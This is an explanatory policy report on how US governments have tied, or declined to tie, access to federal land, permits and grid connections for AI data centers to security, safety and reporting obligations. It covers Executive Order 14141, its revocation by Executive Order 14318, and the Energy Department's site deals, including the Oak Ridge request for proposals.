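# Tying Grid Access and Federal Land for AI Data Centers to Safety Obligations

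## What does an AI data center need from government?

An AI data center is one or more buildings filled with specialized chips, where companies train AI models and run them for users. The largest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Developers need land, permits and power, and in the United States public bodies control much of the access to all three. Some policymakers and researchers have therefore proposed that government offer developers a site, a faster permit or an earlier grid connection in return for accepting duties on the security and safety of their AI. President Biden put a version of this proposal into Executive Order 14141 in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order that July.

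The trade depends on how badly developers need what government controls, and their needs have grown quickly. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in its series *Compute in America* that a 5-gigawatt cluster would be about 50 times larger than the biggest then running, which puts the biggest at roughly 100 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks data centers through satellite images and permit filings. By November 2026 the largest it knew of, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, drew 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. The 96 sites Epoch AI covers have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

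### From bare land to operation

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center with a total capacity of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) in the territory of PJM, the grid operator that runs the transmission system and power market in parts of the East and Midwest. PJM has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them.

The landowner is the first party who can refuse a data center. A private seller cares mostly about price and has no further hold on the project once the sale closes. Local government is next, because zoning determines whether a data center may be built on the site. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of OpenAI's planned Stargate sites, has banned future data centers.

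A federal agency can keep title to its land and grant a developer a ground lease, a long-term contract to build on and use the land. The lawyers Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that the government may also keep regulatory authority and inspection rights. The developer then has to deal with the agency through construction and for as long as the site operates.

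The federal role in environmental review is limited. No federal agency licenses data centers as such, and the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), published on the day Biden signed the order, acknowledged that federal law does not expressly regulate them. A project needs federal approval only if particular features require it. If the site touches federally protected wetlands, the developer needs a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which can take a year and a half to two years. If a federal agency leases the land, funds the power supply or authorizes a transmission line, the National Environmental Policy Act may require that agency to study the environmental effects first. A full impact statement takes about four years on average.

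State and local bodies handle most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists air quality, water and building permits as typical requirements. An air permit is almost unavoidable because nearly every data center keeps diesel generators for backup. For cooling, developers must obtain water rights or the approval of a municipal water system, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A developer who builds on dry private land and takes no federal money may not need a federal agency's consent at this stage.

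The grid is harder to avoid. Before a gigawatt of new demand connects, engineers have to work out whether the existing lines and power plants can handle it, and what must be built if they can't. The approved physical connection is called an interconnection. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how connecting a data center works in PJM. The AI company usually relies on an "eligible customer", typically the local utility, to request transmission service from PJM for the data center. If that customer already takes service from PJM, it gives notice of the new load and amends its agreement. Otherwise it files a request, PJM decides whether a system impact study is needed, and the customer pays for any study.

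FERC found these rules inadequate for the current growth in demand. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of 50 megawatts or more at a single site, connected above 69 kilovolts. The hypothetical data center is twenty times that size. FERC pointed to the Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator, as a model. There, a large load goes through up to three extra studies. The first requires a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus a further $200,000 if the operator needs a detailed electrical simulation. Once connected, the site must send live data on its consumption, change its draw by no more than 20 megawatts a minute, and let the transmission operator disconnect it remotely. So grid operators already make access depend on continuing duties and can enforce them by disconnecting a site, though these duties protect the grid and are unrelated to AI.

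The utility, the grid operator and the state utility commission can each delay a project at this step. Delaware's commission paused all large-load connections while it had the utility write a new tariff, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* explained in June 2026 that FERC supervises the grid operators but had never claimed authority over connecting retail customers, which states have historically regulated.

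Delay is a more common obstacle than refusal. The White House reported a median wait of five years for projects completed in 2023, but that figure comes from a database of power plants and storage projects seeking connection, so it is weak evidence of how long data centers wait. The White House also estimated that building a new transmission line takes four years, while IFP estimated ten. The difference probably depends on whether planning and permitting are counted. To shorten the wait, PJM proposed in November 2026 to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

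Besides a grid connection, the developer needs a contract for electricity. Most have bought it from the local utility, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) observes, at rates that a state commission oversees. The alternative is to build a power plant at the data center. That reduces dependence on the utility, but the developer then needs turbines and the air regulator's approval. IFP reported in 2025 that the largest manufacturer of gas turbines had sold out beyond 2030. Epoch AI finds that even sites that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually.

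The last thing a data center needs is chips. A developer building inside the United States doesn't need an export license to buy them, only a supplier with stock to sell.

Companies can pursue most approvals in parallel, and a good choice of site removes some of them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, workers began clearing land for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, at the end of May 2024. The first building was running about 16 months later and the last two by around November 2026. The site, which has 824 megawatts of computing equipment, therefore took about 29 months, well under the four years for one environmental impact statement. It had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022 and has its own gas turbines, and Texas's main grid lies largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

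### How many chips is a gigawatt?

Proposals for access conditions often set their thresholds in megawatts, while debates about AI capability count chips, so it helps to convert between the two. Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack holding 72 GPUs, the processors that do the AI computation. Nvidia's planning figure at the highest power setting is 227 kilowatts per rack, which is about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the rack's other hardware.

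Some of the gigawatt never reaches the racks. Cooling and electrical losses take a part, and NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* puts total facility power at 1.1 times the power of the computing equipment for Vera Rubin. Network switches and other equipment outside the racks take more. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.14 for these, taken from Nvidia's previous generation. The arithmetic is then:

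- 1,000 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 909 MW for all computing equipment
- 909 MW ÷ 1.14 ≈ 797 MW for the racks
- 797,000 kW ÷ 227 kW ≈ 3,510 racks
- 3,510 racks × 72 ≈ 253,000 GPUs

The peak factor of 1.1 is a vendor's figure for its own product and is probably optimistic for a hot afternoon. With the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for many sites, the total drops to about 199,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's design for complete facilities, fits 1,152 GPUs into each 5 megawatts, or 230,400 per gigawatt. A reasonable estimate is 230,000, give or take 30,000. An operator willing to run the chips below full power could fit up to 40% more, according to Nvidia.

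A threshold in megawatts is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a site can train, partly because the number of chips a megawatt can run changes with each generation. The first building at Abilene held an estimated 50,000 chips of the previous generation on 103 megawatts of power for computing, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, and with the overhead factor of 1.25 that Nvidia gives for that generation, a gigawatt would run nearly 390,000 of them. A gigawatt runs fewer of the newer chips, but each is far more powerful. Sites of the same age also differ. New Carlisle draws about a quarter more power than Abilene, but Epoch AI estimates that it has a fifth less computing capacity.

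Epoch AI estimates that a data center of this size typically costs about $30 billion, mostly for servers and networks, so a $100,000 study deposit is negligible. The developer wants government to provide an early date for grid connection and a site where it can build.

### The exchange

IFP stated the reasoning behind the trade most plainly. If a foreign government steals a powerful model, the public bears much of the harm, while the company that built it bears only its own commercial loss. A company that spent enough to stop state-backed hackers would fall behind rivals that did not, so all of them spend too little. IFP proposed attaching security requirements to government help with energy and permits. A company that accepts the help then gets something of commercial value for its security spending, and any rival that wants the same help must meet the same terms.

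An access condition is a duty that a developer must accept to receive land, a permit, a grid connection or power. Three kinds matter here.

A security condition protects the site, its equipment and its model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has a working copy of the model. A lease might require defenses that can withstand a foreign intelligence service. A safety condition addresses the dangers of the models themselves. It could require the company to let outside experts test how useful a new model is for building biological weapons before the company releases it. A reporting condition requires disclosure of facts such as who rents the computing capacity. This disclosure matters because the arrangement between a data center's owner and the AI company using it is often secret, according to Epoch AI.

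IFP's argument covers the first kind. It applies to safety testing only to the extent that testing also slows a company down relative to its rivals and protects the public from harm that the company would not pay for.

Safety conditions are also harder to apply than most security conditions. A building's owner or operator can guard it, but only the company that trains the models can submit them for testing, and that company may not be the one asking government for anything. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In PJM, the applicant for transmission service is usually a utility. A safety condition therefore has to pass through one or more private contracts before it binds anyone who can carry it out.

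Most of the conditions that governments attach to data centers concern electricity costs, clean power or labor. Executive Order 14141 included clean energy requirements and protections for workers and consumers alongside its security terms. FERC wants PJM to adopt a standard agreement that prevents the cost of grid upgrades from shifting to other customers. The Energy Department pressed PJM to track whether large projects enter service or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the customers responsible for new power plants pay for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Several states have special tariffs for large loads for the same purpose. An aluminum smelter of the same size would raise most of the same concerns, and none of these terms depends on what an AI model can do.

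Even these ordinary conditions can fail for lack of legal authority. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have curtailed large loads without matching new generation. FERC found that the curtailment terms intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

Safety conditions appeal to their supporters because the United States has no general federal statute on AI safety, so an agency that wants a company to test its models mostly has to ask. An agency that leases land or issues permits has something the company wants. Without waiting for Congress, it can get the company to agree by contract to a duty that no law imposes, provided the agency has the power to demand it. But the duty binds only companies that accept the deal, and a developer with private land, state permits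 and its own gas turbines may see no reason to.

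## What did the January 2025 executive order require on federal land?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease some of their land to companies to build frontier AI data centers, and to write duties into the leases. The order's Federal Register text, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines a frontier AI data center as one that can develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. The definition gives no figure for megawatts or chips, although the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) described the planned data centers as "gigawatt-scale".

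The administration's main argument was national security. Tarun Chhabra, then a deputy assistant to the president, expected leading developers to want as much as five gigawatts for training by around 2028, as Parvini (2025) reported in *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*. Chhabra wanted those data centers in the United States to keep adversaries from accessing the systems inside them.

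### The timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three suitable sites, if possible |
| March 31, 2025 | The departments open a competition for the sites, which closes within 30 days |
| June 30, 2025 | They announce winners and set out how winners may apply for leases |
| End of 2025 | Agencies issue the permits needed for construction |
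| January 1, 2026 | Construction begins |
| December 31, 2027 | The data centers run at full capacity |

This left 24 months for construction. OpenAI's site at Abilene, which already had a substation, took about 29.

Companies had at most 30 days to prepare a proposal. It had to cover financing, construction and decommissioning, the AI training planned for the site, and security measures, including rules on access for people and materials. The two secretaries would then weigh sixteen criteria, including the security plan, the company's management structure and the effect on competition in AI. Winning gave a company only the opportunity to apply for a lease and the federal permits.

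A lease only had to set the construction dates as a "target", subject to any legal requirements that had to be met first, so a company that finished in 2029 would not clearly have broken its lease.

In exchange, the winner got a large site, priority with federal permitting staff, and the Energy Department's help in arranging a grid connection by the end of 2027. The order promised no money, though it had agencies look into whether existing loan programs could help.

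The order told the Defense Department to study the environmental effects of AI data centers in general, so that the reviews that leasing federal land can trigger could build on that work and take less time. Agencies were also to look for categorical exclusions, which spare whole classes of low-impact projects from detailed study. IFP thought this fell short of a comprehensive plan to speed up permitting. The law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) that the order could not speed up the many non-federal permits that new power lines would probably need. The order also left out local distribution grids, which states generally regulate.

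### Power, costs and chips

Section 4(h) lists ten terms that the leases had to contain. Six of them concern construction, energy and industrial policy.

The clean-power term was the most demanding. By the time a data center was running, the company had to have procured enough new clean generation to meet its planned needs. The power had to be deliverable to the site and match its consumption hour by hour, so a company could not buy enough solar energy to cover its annual use and still run on gas at night. Nuclear, geothermal, wind, solar and hydropower all counted as clean, but a gas plant counted only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. A separate, much weaker term required companies to "explore" geothermal power, long-duration storage and carbon capture at their sites.

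The company also had to pay for everything, including new transmission lines, the government's environmental reviews, decommissioning the site and rent at fair market value.

The chip term required developers to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced chips from US factories, as far as practicable, or to agree on a plan to qualify such chips for later use. The small-firm term required companies to draw up plans to offer startups any computing capacity they weren't using for frontier training. The remaining term set the construction targets.

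The White House statement also listed high labor standards and prevailing wages among the lease obligations, but none of the ten terms mentions them. Labor plans counted when the departments chose winners, but the order did not require them to put those plans into a lease.

### The terms about AI

The other four terms dealt with the models and with the people who paid for them, built them or used them.

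Term (iv) required the company to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, and the order named model weights among the things to protect. The duty covered anything the company created or kept at the site, and anything it created or used elsewhere as part of its work there. On a plain reading, a company that trained a model on federal land would have had to keep protecting the weights after copying them to a data center elsewhere.

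The Commerce Department was to choose the standards through its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a part of NIST that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025. They were to pick from "available" standards, drawing on guidelines written under two earlier executive orders. President Trump revoked one of those orders, Biden's 2023 order on AI, on January 20, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The guidelines already written under it still existed, but their mandate ended within a week of the January 2025 order. AISI was also to write new security guidelines for frontier training, with no deadline.

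Section 4(i) required the Defense Department to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware at its sites, using the high-impact level of the government's security standards for cloud services. Unlike the ten lease terms, which have no penalties of their own, the regulations had to include penalties. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same rules as far as the law allowed. The regulations were due in January 2026, but Trump revoked the order before then.

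Term (v) came closest to a safety condition. It required anyone owning or operating a frontier AI data center on the land to sign a memorandum of understanding with AISI "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of AI models to assess national-security and other significant risks. The term covered models that anyone developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site.

The order made signing a memorandum of understanding with AISI a condition of the lease, but it left nearly all of the terms to negotiation. It didn't specify what tests to run, what dangers to test for, or whether AISI would get a model before or after its release. Models didn't have to pass any test, and companies had no duty to act on a bad result. AISI gained no power to stop a training run or block a release. A memorandum of understanding also tends to record what the parties intend, and is usually hard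 to enforce in court. AISI could have refused to sign without stronger terms, but the order gave it no minimum to insist on, and the timetable put pressure on the government as well as the companies to finish quickly.

Once a company had signed, it could probably break the evaluation term only by refusing to cooperate at all, whereas it could break the clean-power term by falling short of clean electricity at three in the morning.

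The memorandum might also have bound the wrong company. The order put the duty on a data center's owners and operators, which could be different firms. An AI company that only rented computing capacity might have been neither. If OpenAI had used Oracle's chips on federal land, as it does at Abilene, Oracle could have signed a memorandum about models that it had no right to hand over. The departments could have fixed this by requiring every owner to pass the duty on in its contracts with tenants, but the order did not require them to do so.

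Term (vi) required companies to report who was financing the infrastructure on the site and the development and use of the models running there, so that the government could judge the risk to national security. If the Secretary of Defense or Energy objected to an investor on those grounds, the company had to limit that investor's money or involvement. For example, if a foreign sovereign wealth fund held a stake in an AI company that rented chips at the site, the data center's owner might have had to report the stake, and the secretary could have required the owner to limit the fund's role. Of the four AI terms, this one gave officials the clearest power to refuse, and that power did not depend on how safe the models were. The leases did not have to require reports on training runs or computing capacity, though an applicant had to describe its planned training once, in its proposal.

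Term (vii) required companies to take "appropriate steps" toward the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, including collaborating with the government on regular assessments of their models' implications for national security. The White House statement said these assessments would examine risks to safety and security as well as a model's potential to advance national-security objectives. They applied only to models developed on federal sites, a narrower group than the memorandum covered, but they were at least recurring.

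The same term required companies to give the government access to their models for national-security work at market rates or better. An agency could have paid to use a finished model, but the term gave it no right to inspect the weights or see a model still in training.

### How much could an agency leave out?

The order directed the secretaries to include the ten terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities". A president cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, so if the leasing statutes did not let a secretary demand an agreement on model testing in return for land, the order did not require one. The same sentence made the terms subject to national defense, national security and the public interest, so a secretary could drop or soften a term on policy grounds.

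Each department also had to decide, site by site, whether it had the authority to lease the land for this purpose. The order refers to the sites that pass this check, "if any", which allows for the possibility that none would.

Nobody outside the government could have enforced the list, because the order's last section rules out any right enforceable in court against the United States. If the Energy Department had signed a lease without the AISI memorandum, a safety group could not have used the order to sue. A term in a signed lease would have had more force, because the company would have owed the duty by contract. The term would probably also have outlasted the order, unless the government waived it.

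### Data centers on private land

Section 9 of the order applied nationwide and imposed no safety duty on AI companies. It required federal agencies to assign staff to data center permits, and it required the Army Corps of Engineers to find general permits that data centers could use. The Energy Department had to gather information on how large loads connect to the grid and help list promising sites for nuclear power. The Commerce Department had to report on weak points in the data center industry's supply chain.

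One item in the order would have been a step toward reporting requirements for AI data centers everywhere, not only on federal land. It gave the Energy Department 60 days to publish a nonbinding draft for public comment. The requirements were to cover water use, waste heat and the emissions from producing the data centers' materials and equipment, but not safety.

AISI's one task beyond federal land was to evaluate the security implications of publicly available models that it considered globally significant, wherever developers had trained them. The order did not require developers to help with these evaluations. A company that trained the world's most capable model on a private site in Texas would have had no obligations to AISI under the order.

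### Too weak and too costly

Tech industry groups welcomed the order, while some liberal groups wanted stronger environmental protection, according to Parvini. IFP, which had proposed a similar trade, called the security requirements "not yet sufficient" to stop adversaries from stealing important AI technology. It also thought that requiring clean power put companies building in the United States at a disadvantage.

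The case on security starts from the word "available". IFP listed existing government standards that it wanted data centers to meet, including the high-impact cloud standards that section 4(i) also used. But it argued that even the full list would not protect a data center against the most sophisticated attackers, because the standards were not written for that purpose. It cited a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, which found that such protection would take far more investment than AI companies were on course to make. If IFP was right, a company could have complied fully with term (iv) and still lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service. IFP wanted intelligence agencies to screen staff, track equipment shipments and attack the data centers to find their weaknesses.

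The order commissioned new guidelines from AISI and required the Defense Department to review its hardware rules every year. IFP called the order's requirements "an initial set". But the order did not provide for attack exercises or government screening of staff, which would probably have made the most difference against state-backed hackers.

IFP's main concern about clean power was how soon it would be available, more than its price. IFP estimated that a data center built with Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, cost about $11,250 per GPU per year in capital and $552 in electricity. Clean power at twice the price would have raised the total by less than 5%. Leaving a chip idle costs far more, so developers want power that is available soon and runs around the clock. IFP expected small nuclear reactors to face shortages of workers and parts through 2030. Advanced geothermal was further from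 the necessary scale. A leading pilot project had produced 3.5 megawatts, and a gigawatt would take nearly 300 projects of that size. IFP therefore concluded that gas had to supply much of the power in the near term. Gulf states were already offering AI companies cheap fossil fuels.

Gas would not have met the timetable, though. IFP estimated that an efficient combined-cycle plant would take three years or more to build. A winner chosen in June 2025 could have had one by mid-2028 at the earliest, six months after the order's target, and only if it could get the turbines. Solar panels with batteries might have been quicker, but a site that runs day and night would have needed a great many of both.

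The order justifies the requirement by saying that, without new clean generation, data centers might take clean power from other customers, leave the grid short of power or raise its emissions. The White House added that new supply would keep consumers' electricity prices from rising. New gas plants could also prevent a shortage, so the price argument supports requiring new power more than it supports requiring clean power, and the case for clean power rests on emissions.

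Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* raised a different concern, that meeting so many criteria takes staff and money, which favors the largest companies and might deter private investment altogether. The drafters had foreseen part of this and told the secretaries to pick at least one proposal from a consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified one applied, and to give such applicants technical help. Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council thought these provisions and the evaluations were among the reasons for the new administration to keep the order.

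### What agencies had done by July 2025

For a while it looked as though Trump might keep the January 2025 order. The day he took office, he revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI but left this one in place. That week he told reporters that he would "like to see federal lands opened up for data centers" (Shivaram, 2025, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*).

The Energy Department went ahead with offering the land but dropped most of the conditions. On April 3, three days after the competition was due to open, it announced 16 candidate sites in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). It published a *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which stated that it was not a solicitation. The sites varied widely in capacity. A former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, had been designed for up to 3 gigawatts, while a renewable-energy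 laboratory in Colorado had room for a 100-megawatt data center.

The request kept the order's schedule, with construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. It also suggested that developers could pay all the costs. But it attributed the policy to an order Trump signed on January 23, and the law firm Perkins Coie noted in *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* that the clean-power requirement was gone. For the site at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the department suggested a new 750-megawatt gas plant without mentioning carbon capture. Biden's order would not have counted such a plant as clean. The department asked companies about cooling, local taxes and sharing computing time with researchers. It mentioned physical security and cybersecurity only as examples of "potential challenges", and it asked nothing about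 evaluating models.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on July 23, in the order that set up his own program for data center permits. A day later, the Energy Department chose four sites, including Paducah, Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge in Tennessee (Marshall, 2025, *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*). The department had not yet asked for proposals. According to ExecutiveGov, it expected to do so "in the coming months" and to select companies perhaps by the end of the year.

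The military was no further along. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* that the Air Force had been studying possible bases since early 2025. The magazine traced this work to an order Trump issued in January, but the January order that told the Secretary of Defense to find sites was Biden's, so the Air Force may have been carrying out the first step of Biden's order. The Air Force did not invite proposals until October 15, and its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* attributes that invitation to two of Trump's orders.

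Biden's order allowed agencies to lease land only to the winners of a competition. Neither the Energy Department nor the Air Force had opened a competition before the order was revoked, so they signed no leases under it, and nothing suggests that the Army or Navy signed any. No company owed any of the ten duties, and AISI never had a memorandum to negotiate.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by citing "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The complaint about climate was accurate, as Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) had counted a dozen mentions of "clean power" in the order. The order has no section on diversity, and its closest provisions cover labor standards and consultation with Tribes and local communities. The revocation also removed the security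 standards, investor limits and model evaluations, which the White House had not complained about.

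## What do federal land deals require now?

Federal agencies still offer land for AI data centers, but the presidential order they now follow sets no security or safety requirements for developers' AI. President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14318, on July 23, 2025. Published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), it revokes Biden's order in one sentence and otherwise deals with permits, money and land. Any duties on a developer must come from the agency that leases the site, so they differ by agency.

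### Who qualifies for help

The order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, simulation, synthetic data or inference, which means running finished models. That is enough power for about 23,000 of Nvidia's current GPUs. To get help, a project has to be a "qualifying project", which means meeting any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
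- it adds more than 100 megawatts of load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

A data center project passes the load test by definition. The other tests matter mainly for the chip factories, power plants and transmission lines that the order also covers. Under Trump's order, unlike Biden's, eligibility doesn't depend on what the AI can do, so a 150-megawatt data center used only to answer chatbot queries qualifies.

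The order also offers more than Biden's did. Biden's order promised no money, while Trump's told the Commerce Department to set up financial support that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The order presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger an environmental review. Agencies must look for more categorical exclusions, and the Environmental Protection Agency must change its air, water and waste rules to help speed up permits. The Army Corps of Engineers must consider a new general permit for work in protected waters.

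Much of this help extends to private land, and none of it requires a promise from the developer. A company that can get a faster permit without making any commitments has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for one.

The order tells the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department to competitively lease land on its bases. It mentions security only in instructions to agencies. Financial support must be consistent with national security, for example, and leases on bases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". An agency could use that language to reject a tenant who endangered a base, but the order has no terms on model weights, model testing or investors.

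The order also does not forbid agencies from adding safety terms. The Interior and Energy Departments must consult the Commerce Department about which developers to choose for their sites, and CAISI, the government's model-testing center, is part of Commerce. Commerce could therefore favor developers who cooperate with CAISI, though the order does not direct it to.

### The Energy Department's four sites

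The Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and South Carolina's Savannah River Site in July 2025, then asked for proposals. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, issued the requests for all four sites in September 2025. That appears to be wrong for two of them. The department's science office at Oak Ridge issued that site's request on September 30 and revised it in October, and the department dates the Paducah request to November.

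Paducah has the most detailed plan. In July 2026 the department announced that it had chosen the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the company NextEra to supply its power. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of new gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The announcement does not mention carbon capture, which Biden's order would have required.

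The department expects construction to finish in 2031, at least three years after Biden's target for full operation. Kentucky's Public Service Commission still has to approve the electric service agreement, so a state regulator can hold up the project even though the land is federal. The announcement names no AI company as a tenant and mentions no security or testing duties, although a press release might not list such duties.

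In July 2026, the NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River. Amentum would build a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of generation on site, starting with natural gas and moving to advanced nuclear reactors. According to World Nuclear News, the plan is to supply the data center and add power to the grid. Any lease would still have to settle the security terms.

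The department has pulled back at Oak Ridge. It had wanted to finish negotiations within 90 days of the December 1, 2025 deadline for proposals. But in late August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was not accepting the proposals it had asked for and had turned to sites in Kentucky and Ohio. Earlier that month, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) had presented former wartime land in Tennessee as the next "American Energy Hub". The department also uses that label for Paducah, Kentucky, so it may still want to develop land in Tennessee.

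Idaho's status is unclear. World Nuclear News includes it among the sites where the government sought proposals but names no developer.

The Ohio project, which is outside the group of four, may become larger than any of them. *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (J News Network, 2026) reports that SB Energy has proposed a 10-gigawatt campus on and around the former Portsmouth uranium plant. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a federally owned data center campus in Ohio. This appears to be the same project. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get the government-controlled power.

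An official who helps choose the AI company can ask that company for commitments directly. The government lacks this opportunity at Paducah and Savannah River, because neither Brookfield nor Amentum trains frontier models.

### What Oak Ridge asked of a tenant

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets out the Oak Ridge terms. They bind nobody while the department isn't accepting proposals, and terms at the other sites may differ, but they show in detail what the department wanted from a tenant two months after Biden's order ended.

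The department offered 95 acres beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory and up to 150 acres at the site of the former K-25 uranium enrichment plant. The lease covers only the land, and the tenant must arrange and pay for its own utilities and grid connection.

The land has some advantages over a private site. The area beside the laboratory is exempt from local zoning, which matters more as opposition to data centers spreads. In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll, about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). At the K-25 site, a 2011 environmental assessment may already cover part of the review. A tenant could also apply for a federal loan of up to 80% of eligible costs for some energy projects.

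#### Security

Bidders had to submit a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department expected to refine the plan with the winner, "based on existing standards", to suit the tenant's activities and the site's security needs. It would then review and monitor security for the life of the lease, and could demand further measures or end the lease over a serious risk that the tenant couldn't fix.

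Continuing review of this kind is a real power that Biden's list of lease terms did not spell out. But the request doesn't mention model weights or name a standard for protecting them. The phrase "existing standards" also has the weakness that IFP saw in Biden's "available" standards.

The department seems to have considered its own facilities at least as much as the tenant's models. It banned structures and activities that would harm site security, and it required a fence wherever it considered one necessary. Neither area had security protocols of its own. The K-25 site is next to a history museum with daily visitors, and a preservation agreement restricts building there. The department presumed that a data center on the former plant's footprint would have to convey the plant's scale and be "constructed to draw attention", even though the building might hold some of the world's most valuable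 model weights.

The department also gave security little weight in choosing a winner. It gave the most weight to the bidder's finances and to what the government would receive for the land. Experience came next, a criterion that included the bidder's willingness to comply with security requirements. The project plan and the project description tied for last, and the security plan was one of the project plan's 17 parts.

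#### Foreign ownership

The U.S. Department of Energy set extensive requirements to limit foreign influence. A bidder had to be a US-registered company with a place of business in the country and majority domestic ownership and control. It had to certify that no participant was an "entity of concern", a legal category that includes companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List and those the Pentagon identifies as Chinese military companies. Each participant had to disclose its foreign connections, and the bidder had to report changes within 15 business days.

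The department would keep reviewing these connections throughout the lease. It could order a person or company off the project, and the tenant could not appeal. During negotiations, the department could also add a clause requiring advance notice of nine kinds of events, including new debts to a lender in a country of concern, changes to the board of directors, and the use of equipment with source code written in such a country.

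These checks go further than Biden's because his order did not require majority US ownership and his investor term did not cover equipment. But they may be weaker on AI companies, because Biden's order also covered those companies' investors. The Oak Ridge disclosures cover the bidder and the project's participants, and an AI company that rents computing capacity might not count as a participant. A sublease needs the department's written approval, but renting computing capacity as a service may not count as a sublease. If the AI company were neither a participant nor a sublessee, the department might never learn who had invested in it.

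#### Use of the site

In its request, the department did ask who would use the data center and for how long, but mostly as a financial question. Bidders had to explain how they would find new customers if demand fell short and what they would do if a planned customer left.

A separate clause limits the tenant to uses that the lease expressly permits. The department could use this clause to permit inference but not frontier training, or to permit training only after certain tests. But the request is open to both training and inference, and its stated goal is to develop capacity quickly "to meet commercial market needs". The request also prohibits anything that endangers the health and safety of workers or the community. A lawyer might try to stretch that prohibition to cover a dangerous model, but it appears in a list about whether the project is compatible with a working nuclear site.

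#### Computing, reporting and testing

The department did not ask for access to a tenant's models. It was more interested in computing capacity, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory expected to need as early as October 2028. Bidders could offer its researchers computing time, possibly as part of the rent where the law allows payment in kind.

But that offer could conflict with a federal loan. The loan program generally excludes projects that receive other federal support. It makes an exception for projects on leased federal land, but only if the tenant pays fair market value entirely in cash. A developer who paid part of the rent in computing time could lose the loan. The same might happen if an agency accepted access to models in place of rent.

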